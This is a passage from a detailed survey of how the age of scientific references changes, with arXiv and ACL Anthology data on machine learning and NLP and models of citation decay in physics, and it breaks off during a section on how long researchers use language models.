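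Larivière and colleagues explain the rise since the 1970s in the same way. The number of papers in their database grew more slowly after about 1980, and the average age of all the papers in it rose and fell roughly in step with the ages of references. But authors clearly still preferred newer work, even if slower growth made their reference lists older. In a literature that grows by 4% a year, half of the papers are less than about 17 years old, while half of the references in 2004 were to papers no more than about 7 years old. Larivière and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it is as if authors picked papers at random, with no strong preference for recent ones.

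Slower growth probably can't account for the whole rise. In the simple exponential model, a half-life of 4.5 years means growth and ageing add up to 0.154 a year, and a half-life of 7 years means they add up to 0.099. If the ageing rate stayed the same, growth must have slowed by 5.5 percentage points. It would have had to start at almost 9% a year in the 1950s, with output doubling every eight years, to end at the 3.3% that Pan and colleagues found for the natural sciences.

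The database may also exaggerate the slowdown. It covered 269 journals in 1945 and 3,590 in 1979, but only 3,718 in 2004, so its number of papers would have levelled off somewhat even if science had kept growing. Authors could still cite journals outside it. Verstak and colleagues say that yearly output nearly tripled between 1990 and 2013, growing about 4.8% a year, and references still kept getting older.

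Larivière and colleagues also suggest that science has entered a period of "normal science" with no major revolutions. Citation ages can't establish that, because they would look much the same if researchers were making big discoveries while relying on a larger stock of earlier work.

### Whether online access made references younger

Verstak and colleagues credit search engines and digitised archives for the rise since 1990. The increase between 2002 and 2013, when most journals put their archives online, was about twice the increase between 1990 and 2001. Martín-Martín and colleagues add that Google Scholar ranks results partly by citations, which favours older papers, whereas traditional databases listed the newest papers first. Davis and Cochran object that the rise began in the 1960s, decades before any of these tools existed. They suggest that funders moved towards applied research,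 so the fundamental papers that researchers cite are getting older. None of these studies tested its explanation by comparing journals that had gone online with journals that had not.

In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, Evans (2008) did make that kind of comparison, and he seems to have found the opposite. He combined citation data from 1945 to 2005 with records of how many years of back issues each journal had online from 1998 onwards. He compared each journal, and each subfield, only with itself as more of its back issues became available. He controlled for a general trend over time, article length, the number of references and the age of the words in titles, a rough guide to how new a topic was.

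The mean citation age in Evans's data was 5.6 years. It fell by 0.088 years for each extra year of back issues online, so another fifteen years of issues would bring it below 4.5. He argued that browsing printed volumes exposed researchers to older and less relevant articles, while searching and following links took them straight to what everyone else was citing.

Gingras, Larivière and Archambault (2009), in *Literature Citations in the Internet Era*, replied that citation ages had been rising since the mid-1960s. Evans answered that he accepted this trend and had controlled for it. He was claiming that references were younger than they would have been if the journals had stayed in print only. The two positions are mostly compatible, because online access can slow the rise in citation ages without reversing it. If citation ages rise by 0.13 years per year for a decade while a journal puts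 ten more years of back issues online, the trend adds 1.3 years and Evans's effect removes 0.9, so the average reference still gets older by 0.4 years.

Evans also counted only references to papers from the previous 20 years, so his mean excluded the growing share of references between 21 and 50 years old. But this limit affects the size of the rise in reference age more than its direction, because Larivière and colleagues found that the share of very recent references fell even with a 20-year limit.

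Evans's data stop in 2005, and journal issues from the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s began to appear online in large numbers only in the last two years of that period, so scientists had little time to cite them. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, criticise Evans for not allowing a clearly defined delay between when papers became available and when they were cited. He did use availability in the previous year, but a year is a short time to find a paper, work with it and publish the results.

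A temporary fall in citation ages would fit what happened in the first fields to share preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before formal publication. In astronomy, the age of references began to fall in 1991, when the preprint server arXiv opened, and nuclear and particle physics did the same in the mid-1990s. Larivière and colleagues thought other fields might follow if they adopted preprints. But according to Gingras and colleagues, references in astronomy and these areas of physics got older again from 2000 to 2007.

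The long-term trend doesn't refute Evans. Larivière and his co-authors concede that their analysis of concentration left out online availability, and The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, cautioned against discounting his study for the same reason. A better objection is that Evans modeled the general trend as a straight line from 1965 to 2005. If citation ages rose more slowly after 1998 for some other reason, he could have mistaken part of the shortfall from that line for an effect of online archives. The effect he reports is plausible, but it doesn't show that references across science were getting younger.

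### Archives, research fronts and technical reports

The age of references also depends on the kind of document cited. Burton and Green found that technical reports in physics had a median age of 2.4 years, about half the 4.6 years for physics literature as a whole. Such reports made up less than 3% of the 12,261 references Burton and Green counted.

Laboratories used technical reports partly because journals were too slow, so it makes sense that physicists mainly cited new ones. There were also few old reports to cite, because the number produced had increased rapidly since the Second World War. This increase came from government spending on defence research, and government-sponsored laboratories produced 86% of the reports cited. Some of the difference between 2.4 and 4.6 years is therefore probably due to growth, and Burton and Green's figures can't separate growth from real ageing.

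Burton and Green also compared their result with library loans of technical reports to aeronautical engineers. The median age of the borrowed reports was 1.5 years, about a year less than that of the cited ones. They thought the delay between submission and publication could explain the gap. If so, citations in a fast-moving field would make papers look somewhat older than they are when people read them.

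Journals differ in a similar way. *The Aging of Scientific Literature* (Griffith and colleagues, 1979) found that a journal ages slowly if researchers use it as an archive and quickly if it supports a research front, where people build on one another's latest results. Some journals lost most of their usefulness within a few years, while others aged at about the rate the literature was growing. If the ageing of this second group was measured before correcting for growth, their ageing rate d was close to zero, and researchers cited those journals' older papers less only because there were fewer of them.

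Taxonomy, the naming and classification of species, is an extreme case of an archival literature. *Ozymandias*, a paper about a database of Australian animals, describes taxonomic literature as essentially ageless. When a species has several competing names, the oldest generally takes priority, so taxonomists have to consult the original descriptions. Many species also have very little written about them. One estimate for 1978 to 1987 is 0.01 papers per beetle species per year, or one per century, so the latest work on a given beetle species could easily be a hundred years old.

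Griffith and colleagues also found that the same journal could age at very different rates for different groups of users. A chemist might look up a compound's properties in a decades-old volume, while a colleague reads the same journal only for this month's results. The journal's half-life combines both kinds of use, so it can change when the mix of users changes, even if neither group changes its habits.

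## Reference lists in machine learning and classical AI

In most established sciences, references have been getting older since about 1970, but in machine learning papers the mean citation age fell from about eleven years to less than eight between 2013 and 2022. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, have studied this trend most closely because some of them fear that their field is forgetting useful work.

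### Reference ages on arXiv

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compares the reference lists of about 300,000 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2013 to 2022. The papers come from 15 of arXiv's subject categories, and the reference lists come from Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers. The study averages the ages of each paper's references, then averages those means over all the papers from a year. The table shows eight of the categories, with ages in years.

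| arXiv category | Mean, 2013 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2013 | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 17.6 | 7.2 | 18 | 4 |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 10.9 | 7.6 | 7 | 4 |
| NLP (cs.CL) | 10.9 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Computer vision (cs.CV) | 9.5 | 5.9 | 7 | 4 |
| Security (cs.CR) | 9.7 | 7.6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Data structures and algorithms (cs.DS) | 13.0 | 14.2 | 9 | 9.5 |
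| High-energy physics (hep-ph) | 10.3 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Mathematics, differential equations (math.AP) | 14.9 | 17.2 | 10 | 12 |

The mean age of references fell by 30% in machine learning, 38% in computer vision and 44% in NLP. It rose by more than two years in mathematics and more than three in high-energy physics, and references in data structures also got older, so the fall isn't general to arXiv or to computer science.

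Most of the fall in NLP happened early. The mean had already dropped to 6.8 years by 2018, and it hardly changed between 2020 and 2022. The means for machine learning and computer vision also levelled off.

Nguyen and Eger separately analyzed the references that Semantic Scholar's software marks as highly influential, mainly because the citing paper mentions them several times. These references were about 0.8 years younger than the average reference, and their age fell by 46% across the four AI categories. The trend therefore can't come only from authors adding recent papers they barely used.

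Semantic Scholar misses some references, and because many requests to it timed out, the machine learning figures cover only about half of that category's papers. The means and medians look usable, but the study's figures for the share of old references do not. They put only 17% of mathematics references in 2013 at ten years or older, but the median age was 10, so at least half should be that old.

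### The turn around 2014

The arXiv data begin in 2013, just before the trend in NLP changed direction. Two studies of the ACL Anthology, the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, go back further.

Bollmann and Elliott (2020), in *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, extracted 264,957 references from 8,722 papers in the main NLP conferences and journals. The mean citation age rose from 7.3 years in 2010 to 7.7 in 2013 and then fell to 5.5 in 2019. The median rose from 5 to 6 and then fell to 3.

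*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) covered about 71,500 papers, including workshop papers. In its data, references got older for most of the period from 1990 to 2014, as in other sciences, except for a dip in age around the turn of the century. The share of references at least ten years old then fell from about 30% in 2014 to about 17.5% in 2021, the lowest on record. Over the same seven years, the typical paper's mean citation age fell by nearly 2.5 years.

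The timing of the fall fits the arrival of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and replaced most earlier NLP methods during the 2010s. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall to that change and to rapid growth in the number of papers, but they don't separate the two effects.

The share of old references can fall even if authors cite as much old work as before, because reference lists can get longer. Lists in the ACL Anthology grew by 42% between 2014 and 2021. Suppose a paper in 2014 had 20 references, of which 30%, or 6, were at least ten years old. A paper in 2021 would then have about 28 references, of which 17.5%, or about 5, were that old. The share fell by more than 40%, but the number fell by only about 17%, so longer lists account for about two-thirds of the fall in the share.

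Bollmann and Elliott found the same thing more directly. The average paper in 2019 cited about as many works aged 15 years or more as the average paper in 2010, and most of the additional references were to papers no more than three years old. There were also far more papers in 2019, so the total number of citations to old work rose.

However, those citations went to a less varied set of papers from 2013 onwards, as the number of different old papers cited fell relative to the number of citations they received. The most cited old paper in 2019 introduced BLEU, a standard way of scoring machine translation, and many of the others also described widely used methods or datasets. Some had been of little interest to the field a decade earlier. The 1997 paper on long short-term memory, a type of neural network, received 91 citations in 2019, but no paper in the dataset had cited it before 2014.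 In each year after 2010, more than half of the citations to old work went to papers that had no citations in the dataset in 2010. NLP researchers seem to have replaced one set of old papers with another, and the average age of cited papers can't show that change.

The age of references also varies a lot within NLP. Singh and colleagues grouped papers by pairs of words in their titles. Papers on word alignment or the Penn Treebank, a dataset from 1993, cited some of the oldest work, and papers whose titles mentioned new neural methods cited some of the most recent. Part of the fall could therefore come from a change in what researchers work on, even if the age of references within each topic stayed the same.

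### Why a larger study gives higher ages

In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Lima Ruas and colleagues (2025) compared NLP and machine learning with 20 broad fields from 1980 to 2023. They sampled about 1% of each field's papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of about 240 million papers. Like Nguyen and Eger, they averaged within each paper first.

| Field | Mean citation age (years) |
|---|---|
| NLP | 9.4 |
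| Medicine | 9.5 |
| Machine learning | 9.6 |
| Computer science | 10.1 |
| Physics | 10.8 |
| Mathematics | 11.5 |
| Linguistics | 11.6 |
| History | 14.9 |

NLP ranks first, but its lead over medicine is far smaller than the margin of error. The machine learning figure is also two years higher than the arXiv figure of 7.6 years for 2022.

One reason is that the table pools more than four decades, so it includes the years before references got younger. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the ACL Anthology figures of Singh and colleagues go back to 1965 and their overall mean is only 6.0 years, compared with 9.4 for NLP in OpenAlex.

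The definition of each field probably matters more. OpenAlex labels about 965,000 papers as NLP, more than 13 times as many as the ACL Anthology holds, and 3.7 million as machine learning. Many of these are probably papers from other fields that apply the methods but follow their own fields' citation habits. A paper can also belong to several fields, which makes the fields look more alike. The gap between NLP and mathematics is 2 years in OpenAlex, while the gap between NLP and differential equations was 11 years on arXiv in 2022.

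A narrower sample gives lower ages. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 in Scopus, a commercial citation database. The mean citation age was 4.8 years for papers with industry funding, 4.9 for papers with other funding and 5.0 for papers with none. Funding makes little difference here, but the mean citation age in machine learning can range from about 5 to nearly 10 years depending on the choice of venue and database, so only trends within one dataset are very informative.

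Wahle and colleagues also report declines from peak of 12.8% for NLP and 5.5% for machine learning. Their results section describes these as falls in the share of citations to works more than ten years old, but their abstract describes them as falls in citation age. They also leave unclear whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points. If a share starts at 30%, a relative fall of 12.8% takes it to 26%, while a fall of 12.8 percentage points takes it to 17%. They call the decline relative, but a fall of 12.8 points would nearly match the 12.5-point fall in the ACL Anthology. Either way, the two figures aren't comparable with Nguyen and Eger's 44% and 30%, which are falls in mean age.

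### Classical AI

Classical AI is the older tradition of programming computers to reason using logic, search, planning and explicit knowledge. On arXiv, much of it belongs in the category cs.AI, where the mean citation age fell furthest, from 17.6 to 7.2 years. This drop does not show that classical AI researchers suddenly abandoned old work.

Half of that fall happened between 2013 and 2014, when the mean dropped to 12.2 and the median dropped from 18 to 8.5. The number of papers in the category also fell, from 1,383 to 663, while every other AI category grew. The likely cause is that the conference Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence put its proceedings from the 1980s and 1990s on arXiv in early 2013. If Nguyen and Eger's dataset dated these papers by the year they were posted, a 1990 paper's citation of a 1985 paper would have counted as 28 years old instead of 5.

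Starting from 2014 avoids most of this problem. From then on, the mean age of references fell by 41% in cs.AI and 38% in NLP, even though the number of papers only tripled in cs.AI and grew 18-fold in NLP. If a category's own growth determined the age of its references, the mean should have fallen much less in cs.AI than in NLP.

A change in the mix of papers could explain why it didn't. Suppose papers on classical methods cite work that is 12 years old on average, and papers on neural networks cite work that is 6 years old. If classical papers go from 90% of the category to 20%, the mean falls from 11.4 to 7.2 years even if nobody's citation habits change. These numbers are invented, but something similar must have happened to some extent, because neural networks spread into most areas of AI in these years. Papers in cs.AI also cite the rest of machine learning, so growth in that field makes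 their references younger too.

The fields that AI cites have also changed over a longer period. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced AI's references to other fields from 1950 onwards in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large citation database. Early AI researchers drew strongly on philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. Frank and colleagues note in a summary of the work that AI also came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

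They did not measure citation ages, so the effect of this shift on the age of references is uncertain. Figures from NLP suggest it made references newer in some ways and older in others. Wahle and colleagues found that when NLP papers cite computer science, the cited work is mostly 4 to 10 years old, while work they cite from other fields is more often 10 to 20 years old. Moving from psychology to computer science would make references newer. Citing more mathematics would make them older, since the mathematics NLP papers cite is about 13 years old on average.

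AI journals, whose cited half-lives rose between 1997 and 2013, are a slower-moving part of the field. In NLP, too, journals cite older work than conferences do. In 2017, the average article in the journal *Computational Linguistics* cited 17 works that were at least 15 years old, while papers at the main conferences cited between two and four. Journal articles are longer, but their mean citation age is also higher, at 7.2 years compared with 5.9 for conference papers in the data of Singh and colleagues. Frank and colleagues also observed AI researchers moving from journals to conferences, which would have lowered the average age of references.

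### The dispute over growth

Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall in citation age to the pace of AI research rather than to a bias against old work in NLP, since the categories with the fastest growth in papers also had the largest falls. Security, the only computing category outside AI to grow quickly, fits this pattern too. It had about six times as many papers in 2022 as in 2013, and its mean citation age fell by 22%.

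However, their explanation combines the claim that there are more new papers to cite with the claim that old knowledge goes out of date sooner. Only the second would be a true increase in the ageing rate. A correlation between growth and younger references is consistent with either claim.

They also point out that submissions to the main NLP conferences rose fivefold between 2013 and 2022, so by 2013 standards, 2022 contained "5 years". Taken literally, this would cut the mean citation age from 10.9 to 2.2 years, far below the actual 6.2, so the comparison is useful as an intuition but not as a model of how references change.

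Wahle and colleagues reply that growth does not directly drive the trend. To correct for growth, they divide a field's mean citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers it published that year. The corrected figure for NLP fell by 10.4%, compared with 12.8% before the correction, and they conclude that authors favour recent work for other reasons.

This correction doesn't work, because it adjusts for the size of a literature, while the bias comes from its growth rate. The formula for the mean citation age, 1/(g + d), contains only the growth rate g and the ageing rate d. A field that went from 500 papers to 1,000 in two years therefore has a large growth bias, while one that publishes a million papers every year has none.

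The correction also works in the wrong direction. Growth makes references look younger, so correcting for it should raise a growing field's citation age, but dividing by a larger number lowers it. If yearly output doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 papers and the mean citation age stays at 9 years, the corrected measure falls by 7%. For the same reason, if NLP's output was growing, its corrected decline should have been larger than its uncorrected one. It was smaller, which may be another sign that the 12.8% isn't a change in mean age.

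Wahle and colleagues also found only weak correlations between a field's yearly output and its mean citation age, such as 0.19 for NLP and 0.29 for machine learning. This comparison has the same problem, since output can grow at a constant rate without changing citation ages. The correlation also depends heavily on the period. For machine learning, it was 0.75 from 2000 to 2010 and −0.50 from 2010 to 2020. Output probably rose in both decades, while references first got older and then younger. The figures mostly reflect that reversal and are weak evidence about its cause.

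### Can growth explain the age of NLP references?

NLP provides a test of the formula 1/(g + d). The number of papers in cs.CL rose almost 33-fold, from 219 in 2013 to 7,133 in 2022, which gives a growth rate g of ln(32.6)/9, or about 0.39 per year. If NLP papers didn't age at all (d = 0), the mean citation age would be 1/0.39, or 2.6 years, and any ageing would make it lower. The observed mean is 6.2 years, more than twice this maximum.

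| arXiv category | Papers in 2013 | Papers in 2022 | g | Highest possible mean, 1/g (years) | Observed mean, 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 219 | 7,133 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 662 | 14,625 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 696 | 13,754 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Differential equations | 2,211 | 3,952 | 0.06 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| High-energy physics | 4,642 | 5,174 | 0.01 | 83 | 13.7 |

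The formula fails for all three AI categories and narrowly fails for mathematics. It gives a sensible result for high-energy physics, where d would be about 0.06. Physicists in that field had been posting papers on arXiv since the 1990s, so the number of arXiv submissions is a fair guide to how much they wrote.

In NLP, growth in arXiv's cs.CL category overstates growth in the literature available to cite. The ACL Anthology gained 2,831 papers in 2015, while cs.CL received 587, so most NLP papers at that time can't have been in the category. Much of the later growth came from researchers who had previously published only at conferences and began posting preprints as well. Their earlier papers could already be cited, even though they weren't on arXiv. This change in posting habits would also explain why growth in cs.CL slowed from about 0.60 a year between 2013 and 2016 to 0.18 between 2019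 and 2022.

Conferences are a better guide to how fast the citable pool grows. The fivefold rise in submissions to the main NLP conferences gives a growth rate of 0.18 a year. According to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), the number of papers at ACL itself rose from 147 in 2014 to 864 in 2024, also 0.18 a year. The number at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rose from 412 to 4,036, or 0.23 a year. Even these rates probably overstate the pool's growth, because NLP papers also cite linguistics, mathematics and other subjects that grow more slowly.

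A growth rate of 0.18 still gives a maximum mean of only 5.5 years, slightly below the observed 6.2. The remaining difference arises because the formula assumes growth had always been this fast. NeurIPS published about as many papers in 2015 as in 2014 and expanded rapidly only afterwards. When growth speeds up, there are more older papers to cite than the formula assumes, so references are older.

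If the citable pool in NLP grew at 0.05 a year until 2013 and at 0.18 from then until 2022, a constant ageing rate of about 0.06 means that the mean citation age falls from 8.8 years to 6.2 by 2022. If the earlier growth rate was 0.08, the ageing rate is about 0.04 and the mean falls from 8.1 years to 6.2. In both cases, references get two to three years younger even though authors are as willing as before to cite a paper of any given age. The actual fall was 2.2 years in the conferences and journals that Bollmann and Elliott studied up to 2019, and 4.7 years on arXiv up to 2022.

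Faster growth could therefore account for much of the fall, and perhaps all of it at the main NLP venues. Nguyen and Eger are probably right that the trend isn't evidence of a bias peculiar to NLP. But the calculation doesn't show that ageing stayed constant, because the growth rate before 2013 is a guess and such rapid growth would make a real increase in ageing hard to detect. Settling the question would require counting citations per available paper, as Sandison did, and none of these studies did that.

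### Evidence since 2023

No comparably designed count seems to have extended the arXiv or ACL Anthology series to 2024 or later, but growth certainly continued. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that submissions to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025.

Reference lists may have stopped getting longer. After decades of growth, the average NeurIPS paper went from 56.4 references in 2023 to 55.2 in 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). If lists stop growing, authors who want to cite more new papers will have to cite fewer old ones, which they mostly didn't have to do in the 2010s because lists were growing.

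*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares the age of citations in 2025 papers on three related topics. The mean age was 5.0 years in papers on metrics for evaluating generated text, 3.8 in papers on using language models as judges, and 3.6 in papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In the reward model papers, 62% of citations were to work less than two years old. These young topics have little earlier literature of their own, so their papers would have low citation ages even if researchers were keen to cite old work.

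The other study, *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sorted the citations in 1,746 papers from three 2025 NLP conferences by purpose. Works cited for contrast with the citing paper's own work were 2.3 years old on average, those cited in support were 2.9, and those cited only as background were 3.1. These ages are much lower than the mean of 5.5 years for 2019, but the measures differ. Liu and colleagues counted citations in the text, so a recent paper mentioned five times carries more weight than it would in a reference list. They also left out the 13% of citations that they could not match to a database record. The average age may have fallen since 2019, but we don't know by how much.

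They mainly wanted to see what language models would cite instead. They removed the sentence containing each citation and gave six models the sentences before and after it, along with the section heading and the paper's title, venue and year. They then asked the models to name as many real papers as the missing sentence had cited. All the test papers had appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised their reference lists.

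The models tended to suggest older and more famous papers than the human authors had cited. The age difference was largest for contrasting citations, where the models' suggestions were between 1.6 and 3.3 years older. A model can't suggest papers published after its training, which would explain some of this difference. But the gap for contrasting citations remained when Liu and colleagues compared only papers old enough for the models to have been trained on. The comparison leaves out suggestions that didn't match any database record, at least some of which were papers that don't exist. These made up between 18% and 60% of all suggestions, depending on the model.

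If researchers accepted such suggestions without checking them, reference lists in machine learning would get older. Nobody has shown this has happened. The experiment measured models' suggestions rather than published reference lists, and the six models are no longer the latest. Newer systems that search the web might find more recent papers. Liu and colleagues gave one model live web search, but they report only its effect on how critical the citations were, not on their age.

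## Following papers and language models forward from their release

Forward (diachronous) tracking follows the papers or language models from one year to see when they peak, how quickly they decline and which ones hardly decline. Reference lists show the age of the cited work, but they can't show what happens to a particular paper.

The main weakness of forward tracking is that recent releases have had less time to collect citations. Citations to a 2023 language model cannot peak five years after release until 2028, so newer releases can look short-lived just because their citation records are short.

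### A formula for a paper's citation history

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a formula for the citations of a single paper and tested it mainly on the Physical Review journals of the American Physical Society. They assume that a paper's chance of receiving a citation at time t after publication is proportional to

η × c(t) × P(t)

The first factor, η, is the paper's fitness, which covers everything that makes it more attractive than other papers of the same age and popularity. Wang and colleagues treat it as a measure of how researchers respond to a paper, not of its intrinsic value. The second factor, c(t), is the number of citations the paper already has. It represents preferential attachment, the tendency of highly cited papers to attract more citations. Wang and Barabási (2021) explain in *The Science of Science* that this can happen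 even if researchers don't know the citation counts, because they often find papers in other papers' reference lists, where highly cited work appears more often.

The third factor, P(t), is ageing. It follows a lognormal curve, the same shape that Yin and Wang later found after correcting for growth. Combining the three factors with exponential growth in the number of papers gives the total number of citations by time t:

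c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ)/σ

Here m is the average number of references in a paper, which Wang and colleagues set at 30, and λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so it rises from 0 to 1 as the paper gets older. The immediacy, μ, determines how soon the citations come, and the longevity, σ, how widely they spread over time. Each citation makes the next more likely, so citations compound, but this growth gradually stops as the paper ages.

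For one physics paper, Wang and colleagues estimated λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. When t becomes very large, Φ(x) reaches 1, so the paper's lifetime total is 30 × (e^2.87 − 1), or about 499 citations. The immediacy converts to a time of e^7.38, or about 1,604. That would be absurd in years or months, so the unit must be days, which makes it 4.4 years. The formula then gives this history:

| Years since publication | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Lifetime |
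|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 11 | 33 | 113 | 231 | 363 | 422 | 499 |

Wang and colleagues call e^μ the impact time and describe it as the time a paper takes to collect the bulk of its citations. But this paper has only 96 citations after 4.4 years, less than a fifth of its lifetime total, and its diachronous half-life is 11 years.

The difference comes from preferential attachment. A paper with the same μ and σ but a relative fitness of only 0.25 would receive 8.5 citations in its lifetime, half of them within 4.8 years. The fitter paper's half-life is more than twice as long, although both papers have the same ageing curve. A group of papers can therefore have a longer half-life than another because its papers are more popular, even if both age at the same rate.

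The formula can also explain changes that citation counts over a short period would misrepresent. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its papers collect within about two years. Between 1998 and 2006, the impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* fell from 38.7 to around 30. Yet Wang and colleagues estimate that the lifetime citations of a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 for a paper published in 1996 to 573 for one published in 2005. Over the same period, the impact time rose from 2.4 to 4 years. *Cell* papers were becoming more influential, but more of their citations were arriving too late to be included in the impact factor.

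### How well the formula predicts

Wang and colleagues used the early citations of physics papers from the 1960s to predict their total citations 30 years after publication. The predictions used five years of citations according to the article's text, but ten according to a figure caption. The actual total fell within the predicted range for 93.5% of papers. Three older models badly underestimated the total for more than half the papers.

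Wang, Mei and Hicks repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) and got implausible estimates for 14.75% of papers, with enormous prediction errors. They found that short-term citations alone predicted a paper's long-term citations better than the formula did. In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's developers blamed overfitting, meaning that the estimates had followed random noise in the early counts. They reported that standard corrections prevent this and that their model then beats the simpler method. The formula is therefore more convincing as a description of complete citation histories than as a forecast from a few years of data. It has three adjustable numbers for each paper, so it can fit many different curves.

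The model also assumes that a paper with twice as many citations is exactly twice as likely to receive the next one. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) argues that this doesn't hold in real citation networks, but that correcting for it would make the model too complicated.

In the formula, a paper's citations can start slowly, but once they decline, they can't rise again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore misses late revivals, such as the renewed interest in old superconductivity papers after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s.

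### Whether newer papers fade faster

*Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) compared papers from different decades in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics. It used English-language articles in the Web of Science up to 2010 and concentrated on the most cited 10% in each field. Citations to these papers usually peaked two to seven years after publication and then fell. In all four fields, citations to newer papers peaked sooner and fell faster.

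Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues define a paper's half-life as the time from its best year for citations to the last year in which it receives at least half as many. This half-life became steadily shorter in years, but it stayed roughly constant when measured by the number of papers the field published during that time, apart from a slight recent rise in medicine and biology. For example, a half-life of ten years in a field that publishes 100,000 papers a year equals a million papers, as does a half-life of five years if output doubles. They conclude that attention depends on the number of papers published rather than on time. This is the evidence for crowding out that Traag reviewed.

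However, the newer papers had much less time to show a long half-life. A paper that peaked in 1970 had 40 years in which a late burst of citations could extend its half-life, while one that peaked in 2000 had only ten. The time to peak has the same problem, because Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues left out papers that peaked after 2005. A paper from 1970 could be included if it peaked by age 35, but one from 2000 had to peak by age five.

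One of their checks suggests this matters. When they measured the half-life only up to the first drop below half of the peak, which comes much sooner, it did not get shorter in years, and it got clearly longer when measured in papers published. The decline in the original half-life is therefore weak evidence that scientists are forgetting papers faster, and the agreement with the number of papers could be partly a coincidence.

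### Separating ageing from growth and popularity

Higham, Governale and colleagues (2017), in *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations*, tried to isolate the effect of ageing on citations in six Physical Review journals. They followed 14,742 articles from their publication in 2000 to the end of 2015. To correct for growth, they gave each citation less weight if the citing journal was publishing more papers, so a citation counted as half if the journal's output had doubled since early 2000.

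They then grouped articles that had the same number of citations so far and compared how quickly each group gained more. This removes the effect of popularity, which lengthened the half-life of the example paper above. From about three years after publication, each group's citation rate fell exponentially, halving every 3.0 to 3.8 years depending on the journal. The number of citations the articles already had hardly affected this speed. The rate fell slowest in the nuclear and particle physics journals, where research depends on large machines that take years to build.

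Their correction removes only part of the effect of growth. It removes the extra citations that new papers bring but not the extra competition for places in reference lists, so their rate of decline corresponds to g + d rather than d alone. The correction lowered the journals' citation totals by 7% to 24%, so the difference is modest here, but the same method would make machine learning papers appear to age much faster than they do.

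Higham and colleagues also analyzed articles from 1989 to 1991 in five of the journals, where the halving time was longer, at 4.4 to 5.5 years. They followed these articles for about 25 years and the newer ones for only 15, and they warn against comparing the two directly. If ageing slows down as papers get older, following them for longer will produce a longer halving time, so the difference may not mean that physics papers now age faster.

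There is good evidence that it does slow down. Reisz, Servedio and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of sustainability in scientific work*, studied 577,870 papers that the American Physical Society published between 1893 and 2015. They found that a paper's chance of citation was roughly proportional to

(k + 1) × (t + 1)^(−1.42)

where k is the number of citations it already has and t is its age in years. With k fixed, the chance takes about 1.3 years to halve from age one, but 6.9 years to halve from age ten.

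A few papers age far more slowly. For the thirty most cited papers, excluding reviews, the exponent was below 0.85 instead of 1.42. Reisz and colleagues tested whether early citations could be used to identify such papers. They took 814 papers that had at least 200 citations by the end of 2005 and estimated each paper's exponent from its first 200 citations. A low exponent predicted well that a paper would receive at least 50 citations in a single year ten years later, with an accuracy score that reached 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test covered only papers that were already highly cited.

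Reisz and colleagues also simulated citations up to 2050, assuming that the number of papers grows by 5.9% a year. They predicted that only 3.6% of citations in 2050 will go to papers published by 2015, and concluded that about 95% of today's work will be outdated within three decades. The simulation doesn't support that conclusion, because the older papers' share is low mostly due to growth in the number of papers. At that growth rate, papers published by 2015 will make up only about 13% of all papers in 2050, so they would get about 13% of citations even if references were chosen at random. Ageing lowers that share further, to 3.6%.

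### How long researchers use a language model

The most detailed studies that follow papers forward from publication are in physics. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of papers from one year's machine learning conferences, although such a study would avoid many of the problems with reference lists.

The closest evidence comes from *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), which tracked 62 large language models (LLMs) through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. The models include early ones such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa and later ones such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. Researchers could either download each model or use it through an online service.

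Many papers mention a model without using it; a 2025 paper might cite GPT-3 only to describe the history of the field. Trišović therefore used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify the sentences around each citation by whether the researchers had used the cited model to produce their results. Using a model to polish the text did not count. By this standard, 22,504 papers, or about a fifth, had adopted a model. On a hand-labelled sample, the classifier wrongly marked 6% of background sentences as adoption and found only 58% of the sentences that described adoption. The missed sentences lower the totals, but they should not change the shape of a model's curve much if the errors are similar in every year.

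Trišović then calculated two measures for each model:

- Time to peak is the model's age when the yearly number of adopting papers is highest.
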